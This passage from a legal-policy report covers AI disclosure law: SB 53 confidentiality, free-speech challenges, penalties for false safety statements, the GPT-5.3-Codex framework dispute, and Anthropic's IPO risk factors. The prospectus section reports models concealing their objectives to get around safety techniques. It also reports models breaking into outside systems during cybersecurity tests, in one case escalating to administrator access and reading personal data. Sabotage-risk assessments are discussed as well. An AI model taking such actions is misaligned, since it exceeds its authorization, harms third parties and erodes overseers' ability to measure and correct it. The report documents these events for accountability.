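Readers of the second version can work out that the filters cut the increase from 200% to about 17%. They can also see some reasons for doubt. Groups of 30 are small, and four prompts got past the filters during the test, so determined attackers will probably find more. A vetted biologist would still need the task list to judge whether success in the test meant much in a real laboratory.

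Criminals can learn even from the better version that the unfiltered model is worth stealing. But they could guess as much about any leading model, and the public has no other way to learn that this model's safety depends on the filters.

### Filings the public never sees

California exempts critical safety incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act, the law that lets anyone request government documents. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access, and their stated reason is that these filings may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

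The exemption lets the state refuse a records request, but separate rules govern sharing between agencies. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the decision is theirs. A federal agency would handle requests for its copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has different exemptions.

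Internal-use summaries get stronger protection. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and the clause on sharing doesn't mention the summaries. A legislator who wanted to read one would have to argue that the law allows it by implication. Such caution is practical because an office that holds every leading developer's account of its internal risks is an obvious target for spies.

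EU law has the same aim but leaves more to judgment. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and to request only the data they strictly need. This duty covers documents that developers of general-purpose models hand over. Anyone can still ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse if release would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, a test that California's exemption lacks.

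### Publicity and candor

The best-known argument for confidentiality comes from aviation. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes what remains, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish those who filed them. People have reported many of their own mistakes under this system.

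SB 53 compels AI companies to report, so confidentiality shouldn't be needed to get them to file. It may still affect how much they write, because the law requires so little detail. A company that trusts the state to keep its report confidential has less reason to provide only the minimum.

Hiding a company's identity is also harder when only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the state published an account of a model escaping from a cybersecurity test, journalists would probably identify the company within a day.

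One drawback of confidentiality is that it removes the pressure that customers, journalists and competitors put on developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, public disclosures created that pressure. Keeping causes and technical details confidential for a while seems reasonable, but the case for hiding that a serious incident happened is much weaker.

### The dispute over cryptography

In a case disclosed in December 2026, publishing everything could have caused great harm. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) revealed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't simply remove them. The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" methods that rely on different mathematics.

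OpenAI and Anthropic reported the cryptography flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They stressed that the public faces no immediate threat. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, agreed and called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

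The companies publish some of these findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication informed defenders without giving attackers anything to break. The December flaws, however, concern methods that people rely on today.

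The joint statement is a fairly good model for a redaction. Readers learn what kind of system is affected, which standards are safe and what to do, but not how to carry out an attack. The omission of dates is more debatable. Dates could show rivals how capable a model has to be to find the flaws, but outsiders also need them to check the claim that the companies reported "promptly". VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the government and the companies had been discussing the matter since the summer.

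The main disagreement is about research. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The National Security Agency (NSA) is now considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The companies reply that testing models before release gives defenders time to act, and that labs outside the United States could also find such flaws.

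Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, takes a similar view in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of flaws in systems already in use. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself, because cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks and nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay in one country. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. Her distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about theft, because unpublished discoveries can still be stolen and slowing discovery would leave less to steal.

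The public would have learned little about any of this under SB 53, because developers don't have to publish transparency reports for unreleased models. Cal OES might have received an internal-use summary if a company had assessed the flaws as a catastrophic risk, but the summary would have needed to describe only the capability, not the mathematics. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in an agreement with the NSA could override a duty under state law.

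### How far the state can compel speech

Companies can also refuse disclosure on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and courts apply it to businesses. Whether a company succeeds depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can compel a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to other rules on commercial speech, requiring the state to show that the rule directly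 serves a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court refused because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't provide and because abortion is a controversial subject. It added that it wasn't questioning ordinary factual disclosures about commercial products.

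The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this probably compelled companies to give opinions on contested political questions, which isn't commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state.

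### xAI's challenge

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on 12 topics. The company argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help the public decide whether to use xAI's model "relative to the other options". He therefore considered them likely commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI hadn't identified its secrets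 specifically enough.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had published no decision by November 28, and the duty to publish summaries remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI told the court that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals. California answered that the law asks only for general descriptions. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end, which is a good question about a law that names 12 topics and doesn't specify how much detail each one needs.

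The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the court's reasoning could undo other transparency laws, including future ones.

### Would SB 53 survive?

California would start with the disclosures that are easiest to defend. A model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product, and incident reports resemble the accident reports that governments have long required from other industries. The risk assessments also concern the company's own product, unlike the notice in *NIFLA*, and the company chooses its own tests and words. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and AB 2013 does not, so a claim that the state had taken those secrets would be weaker against SB 53.

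A challenger would concentrate on the framework and the published risk assessments. The state defines "catastrophic risk" and requires a company to discuss publicly how its product might contribute to more than 50 deaths. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and a company must write about it even if it considers the risk exaggerated. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. A challenger could add that customers don't need to know how a company uses a model internally, and that the state could protect the public by collecting the assessments confidentially.

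Both sides can cite a more recent ruling on climate reporting. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court treated AI the same way, "18 of 30 people succeeded" would look like the disclosures it allowed, and "the risk of catastrophe is low" more like those it blocked.

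SB 53 would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest and the law leaves companies a lot of freedom in what they write. If a court applied strict scrutiny, it might well strike down the requirement to publish risk assessments. The requirements to disclose product facts and report incidents would still have a good chance of surviving, because the court could review them under a more lenient test. SB 53 has a severability clause, so striking down one requirement wouldn't automatically end the others. A Ninth Circuit decision wouldn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, so a company might have to publish in one state what it could lawfully keep private in another.

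## Liability for false statements and broken commitments

A developer may redact parts of a document, but the rest has to be true, and the developer has to do what it has promised. In SB 53, the California Legislature set penalties for four kinds of wrong by large frontier developers:

- *Not publishing*: releasing a model without a transparency report, for example, or failing to file an internal-use summary.
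- *Not reporting*: missing the deadline for a critical safety incident.
- *Misleading*: making a materially false or misleading statement on certain subjects.
- *Not following the framework*: breaking a commitment in the developer's own safety framework.

Good faith can excuse a false statement, but the law has no such exception for a missing report or a broken commitment.

One event can involve several of these wrongs. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes a Google release from February 2026. An updated version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been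 running on the new model. If so, Google may have published its report a week late and misled people about which model they were using. Google said it had run extra safety evaluations, which might show that it followed its framework but wouldn't replace a missing report.

### The two false-statement rules

No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about how it implements or complies with its safety framework. New York and Illinois copied both rules, which apply there from January 1, 2027.

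The rules cover any statement on these subjects, including those in interviews and confidential filings as well as system cards. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statement or suffered harm. But the subjects are narrow. A company that lied about its chatbot's effect on teenagers would probably not break either rule, because that effect isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but SB 53 provides no penalty.

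The word "materially" excludes trivial errors from liability. SB 53 doesn't define it, but in other areas of law a fact is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important to a decision. Reporting a score of 71% instead of 70% would normally be immaterial, but it could be material if the company's danger threshold was 70.5%.

The exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely believes an unreasonable claim gets no protection.

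Suppose a developer reports in March that its model helped 10% of novices complete a weapons-planning test, below its danger threshold of 20%. In June, testers find better prompts and the figure rises to 30%. The March report accurately records what the company knew then, and SB 53 doesn't expressly require a correction. But if the company cites the 10% in July as the model's current ability, the claim is misleading and clearly material, and anyone there who has seen the June result can't claim good faith. The company's liability is less clear if it leaves the old figure on its website without a date, since it could argue that it "made" the statement only in March.

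Suppose a chief executive predicts that the next model's filters will stop "almost all" attempts to get help with a weapon, but after release they stop 60%. A wrong prediction isn't automatically a false statement, so a court would ask what the company knew at the time. The exception would probably apply if the filters had stopped 95% of attempts in early tests, but it wouldn't if testers had already reported 60%. An executive who never asked for the results might have acted in good faith but would struggle to show that the forecast was reasonable.

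*A safeguard that was never deployed.* A system card describes a filter that checks every request for help with biological weapons, but the company never turned it on for business customers. The description is false and almost certainly material. The company might still qualify for the exception if it relied on a deployment record that an engineer had falsified, but not if it never checked whether the filter was on. If the framework promised the filter, the company has also broken its framework, and an honest mistake wouldn't excuse that.

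### What a violation costs

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Who seeks or imposes it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, in court | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; also covers a missing audit from 2028 | Attorney General, in court | From January 1, 2027 |
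| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Since August 2, 2026 |

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, the amendments cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation could previously have cost a developer $10 million, and each later one $30 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for the reduction.

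Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, it would take in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about eight minutes. Its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times the California maximum. The EU can also fine a developer of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

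The state penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company promises a filter in its framework and runs a model without it for 100 days. California can seek at most $1 million if the whole period is one violation, but up to $100 million if each day is a separate one. A false sentence that appears in a framework, a system card and a blog post could likewise count as one violation or three.

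SB 53 ties the penalty amount to "the severity of the violation" and doesn't mention the violation's duration. In New York and Illinois, companies have a good argument against daily penalties for false statements and broken commitments, because lawmakers there set an explicit daily penalty for failing to register but not for these violations. Those two states also leave open whether a "subsequent" violation can be part of the same lawsuit as the first or must come after a court has ruled on the first. EU law is clearer about duration, which the Commission must consider when it sets a fine.

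### Who may sue

Only a state's attorney general can seek these penalties. Cal OES can't sue a company that sends it a misleading report, and neither can a customer or a rival. In California, an employee can sue over retaliation for reporting a violation, and investors have separate claims under securities law.

The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly expressly declined to create a private right to sue over violations. California's SB 53 has no such provision. Only the Attorney General can seek its penalty, but it preserves remedies under other laws. A private plaintiff might therefore try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break some other law. The plaintiff would need to have lost money or property and could get only restitution or a court order. Companies would argue that lawmakers wanted the Attorney General alone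 to enforce SB 53, and no published ruling settles the question.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that this rating required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

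The dispute is about whether the requirement had a further condition. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that its existing wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High model required the safeguards. OpenAI judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy and told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

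Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The April 2025 analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* came out ten months before anyone had a stake in the dispute. It said the framework "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, and it didn't mention autonomy. The critics' interpretation was therefore the natural one, though even a careful reader wasn't certain of it.

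A second weakness in OpenAI's defense is that the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The same system card reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to accept without better evidence, though it doesn't prove the model could have worked alone, since government experts were using it. OpenAI also conceded that its internal monitoring wouldn't have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. If the framework did require the safeguards, the state would have a fairly strong case.

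The claim that OpenAI broke its framework looks stronger than a claim that it misled anyone. The system card's introduction refers to "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead a reader who stopped there, but OpenAI explained its interpretation later in the same document. A court would still have to interpret OpenAI's ambiguous promise. In contract disputes, courts often interpret ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

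The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office has announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Bonta may also be able to act on the binding security commitments that OpenAI made to his office when it restructured in 2025.

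### Consumer-protection law

General consumer-protection laws covered misleading safety claims before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so good faith is a weaker defense than under SB 53.

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners found weapons in schools. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without paying a fine, agreeing not to make unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC usually can't obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can if the company later breaks the settlement order.

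California's consumer protection laws cap penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted more than 240,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 each. The penalty came to about $302 million after a 2022 appeal. An AI company that showed the same false safety claim to every customer could owe far more under these laws than under SB 53. The state can also seek a court order to stop the conduct, a remedy SB 53 doesn't expressly provide.

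Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive-practices law on June 1, 2026, alleging that they launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements, including its mission to benefit "all of humanity", with harms that the state attributes to the product. A mission statement is weak evidence of deception because courts tend to treat it as promotional talk that no reasonable customer takes literally. A specific factual claim, such as that a particular filter was running, is much easier to prove false.

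Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that other states are jointly investigating OpenAI on a wide range of topics. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Consumer law also applies to developers too small for SB 53's penalties. But it mainly protects buyers, so it would be harder to use against a company that misled Cal OES in a confidential summary about a model it never sold.

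### The Cruise crash report

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, shows how an incomplete report can become a bigger problem than a late one. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash, and it did so the next day but left out the dragging.

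Several authorities then acted:

| Date | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| November 14, 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

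The three payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. Losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash itself and the high cost of the business contributed to these outcomes, along with the false report.

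An AI developer that made the same omission in California would face a weaker response. SB 53 creates no permit that the state could suspend. A report to Cal OES needs only a "short and plain statement" of the incident, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to include the worst detail. The state could answer that a half-truth is misleading, but the false-statement rule applies only if the report concerns catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, and a report about a single injury might not meet that condition. The state could avoid that problem by arguing that a report that omits the worst detail isn't "compliant".

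### Does liability make companies say less?

Critics of these rules worry that the legal risk that encourages companies to write vague safety frameworks will also make them less candid in other disclosures. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports this concern. OpenAI supplied much of the evidence against itself by admitting that its wording was ambiguous and its tests were weak. Another company's lawyers might cut such admissions from its next system card.

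xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, which it had dropped by June 2026, offers another example. Gallagher reports that xAI's August 2025 framework already contained the limit. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. Under the law, that number would have given the state an unusually simple case. The timing of the limit's removal fits the critics' theory, but xAI could have had other reasons.

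Liability may also affect what companies conclude about their models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, describing an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" when a finding of danger would force a slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a law that penalizes broken commitments adds to this pressure, because a company that finds its model below the threshold can't be penalized for failing to apply the safeguards required above it.

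Still, companies can't solve the problem by saying nothing, because they must cover the required subjects. The exception also protects honest statements that were reasonable when made. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept publishing system cards that are far longer than SB 53 requires and include results that make them look bad.

A $1 million penalty, which some companies earn in minutes, could discourage candor more than it discourages broken promises. A company gains almost nothing by voluntarily disclosing a failed test, so even a small legal risk may be enough for a lawyer to delete the disclosure. But delaying a major model to finish a promised safeguard could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the same penalty will hardly affect that decision. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that promptly correct their own errors, and by setting much higher penalties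 for advertising safeguards that a company knew it had never deployed.

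## Disclosing AI risk to investors

US securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, forbids companies from misleading people who buy or sell their shares. The ban covers private as well as listed companies, so a false claim about a safeguard can break both securities law and SB 53. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe the risks that matter to buyers. Anthropic did this in October 2026, before the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, and its filing covers many of the dangers that the transparency laws address.

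### What matters to an investor

Securities law is concerned with "material" facts. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that might not happen, courts weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

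For disclosure to investors, the size of a risk is measured by the loss to investors, which can be much smaller than the loss to everyone else. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and its models have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion a year. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $150 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's value. A court wouldn't rely on this arithmetic alone, and many investors would want to know about any chance of losing everything. But the calculation leaves out most of the harm, which would fall on people who don't own shares.

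A fact can also be material without endangering anyone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had been delayed by more than a month in training a new model. If such a delay reduced a $1.5 trillion valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, a hundred times the expected loss from the catastrophe.

Small safety failures can matter to investors too. In 2018, Google found a bug that had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts on its social network, Google+. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Its parent company, Alphabet, didn't mention the bug in its next quarterly reports and told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. Shareholders sued after the press revealed the bug. The Ninth Circuit let the main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for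 $350 million in 2024.

The risk of human extinction fits this framework badly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That estimate matters greatly to investors as people, but it hardly helps them choose between Anthropic and a supermarket chain, because extinction would make both investments worthless. Before the filing, the commentary site The State of AI argued that such a warning was either the most material risk factor in history or "a category error".

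### The filings and the fraud rule

A company that goes public has to make several kinds of disclosure:

| Document | When it is due | What it must cover | Who can sue over a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Before the company first sells shares to the public | Material factors that make the investment risky, along with finances and governance | The SEC, and buyers, who don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them |
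| Annual and quarterly reports | Regularly after listing | Updated risk factors; each year, also how the company manages cybersecurity risk | The SEC, and investors, who usually have to prove intent or recklessness |
| Current report (Form 8-K) on a cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | The incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company | As for periodic reports |

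The general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers any materially misleading statement made in connection with buying or selling securities. Courts have applied it beyond official filings, to press releases and interviews that investors could be expected to rely on, so it could also cover a system card. But a company may withhold a material fact unless another rule requires disclosure or the silence makes its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the anti-fraud rule to sue over silence alone.

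A 1995 law generally prevents investors from suing a listed company over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of. The law doesn't stop the SEC from suing, and it doesn't cover IPOs, although courts often protect IPO forecasts that carry such warnings. It also doesn't protect statements about the present. For example, it may cover "we expect our next filter to stop most attacks" but not "our filter is running."

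Warnings can mislead if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility, which was a central issue in the Google+ case. A developer would run the same risk if it warned investors that its models "could" escape a test environment when it knew that one had, and the escape was material.

### AI-washing

The SEC uses the term "AI-washing" for false or exaggerated claims about AI. It brought its first two such cases in March 2024, against small investment advisers. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data to pick investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but couldn't support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC relied mainly on rules about what advisers tell their clients, so neither case tested what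 an AI developer may tell its shareholders.

In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

In a more serious case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the privately held shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025, and the SEC also sued him. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on the app, when contractors in the Philippines did so by hand. According to prosecutors, the true rate of automation was effectively zero. The case shows that securities fraud law can apply to a startup that is nowhere near an IPO.

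Shareholders bring their own cases. In June 2025, Apple shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had exaggerated how soon it could add advanced AI features to its assistant, Siri.

In all these cases, the AI allegedly did less than the company claimed. A frontier developer might instead understate what its model can do, for example by reporting that the model can't help make a weapon when it can. Investors would find that harder to notice, since the product would work as advertised and sales might never suffer.

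Cases about safety claims are less common. Shareholders sued Tesla in 2023 over statements about the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in 2024, partly because many of the statements concerned future plans. Investors also sued Evolv, whose weapon scanners led to the FTC case.

The best precedent is the SEC's case against Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, without mentioning that an internal review had already identified a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software. A second crash followed, and the two killed 346 people. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors. The case shows that the SEC can treat a false assurance about public safety as securities fraud, but the agency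 acted more than three years after the second crash.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the S-1, to the SEC on June 1 and released the public version on October 26. A company must publish its S-1 and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Readers can therefore compare the versions to see what Anthropic added after its models broke into other organizations' systems.

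Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing to risk factors, or 28%, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15% at most. But page counts are a weak measure of candor. Companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic ranks first, with 69,800 words, in a chart that accompanies Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ranks second with 50,400, although quantum computers are not expected to escape human control.

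The content is more unusual than the length. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It also makes several more specific admissions:

- *Oversight*: Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline.
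- *Internal use*: Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models.
- *Competition*: Its success depends largely on having the best models, and their abilities may advance faster than the company can develop safeguards.
- *Insurance*: No single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

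Anthropic disclosed to investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic had announced the break-ins about three months earlier, but the disclosure made the account part of a document that share buyers can sue over.

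Anthropic presents regulation mainly as a threat to its business. It warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models didn't cause it. It also describes its dispute with the Pentagon, which labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that a federal appeals panel upheld the label in September and that Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

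The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would translate catastrophic risk into terms that securities lawyers recognize, and much of its IPO filing does this. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that harms to the public appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing even lists the company's public statements about the dangers of AI as a risk factor, since they "may be used against us in litigation".

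OpenAI may eventually provide a second example. It submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026 but hadn't decided when to go public, as Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Outsiders can't read such a draft until the developer makes it public, though the SEC can ask questions about it before then.

### Compared with the safety documents

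Anthropic's safety documents are more useful for judging how dangerous a particular model is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of taking misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Others can dispute this judgment, and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside the report. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a section on external review of such reports.

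The published tests are also more specific than the risk factors. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in certain computer-use tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). An investor who read only that bad actors might use AI to build chemical weapons wouldn't learn about these results.

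SEC staff can ask a company to clarify or add to its disclosures, but they don't check the science behind them or test models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The banks that sell the shares have a stronger reason to investigate because they can also be liable for false statements, but their expertise is in finance.

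Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down existential risk in the filing, mentioning it only briefly and treating misalignment as a fairly ordinary problem, but Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Mills compares the filing with those of other companies going public, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

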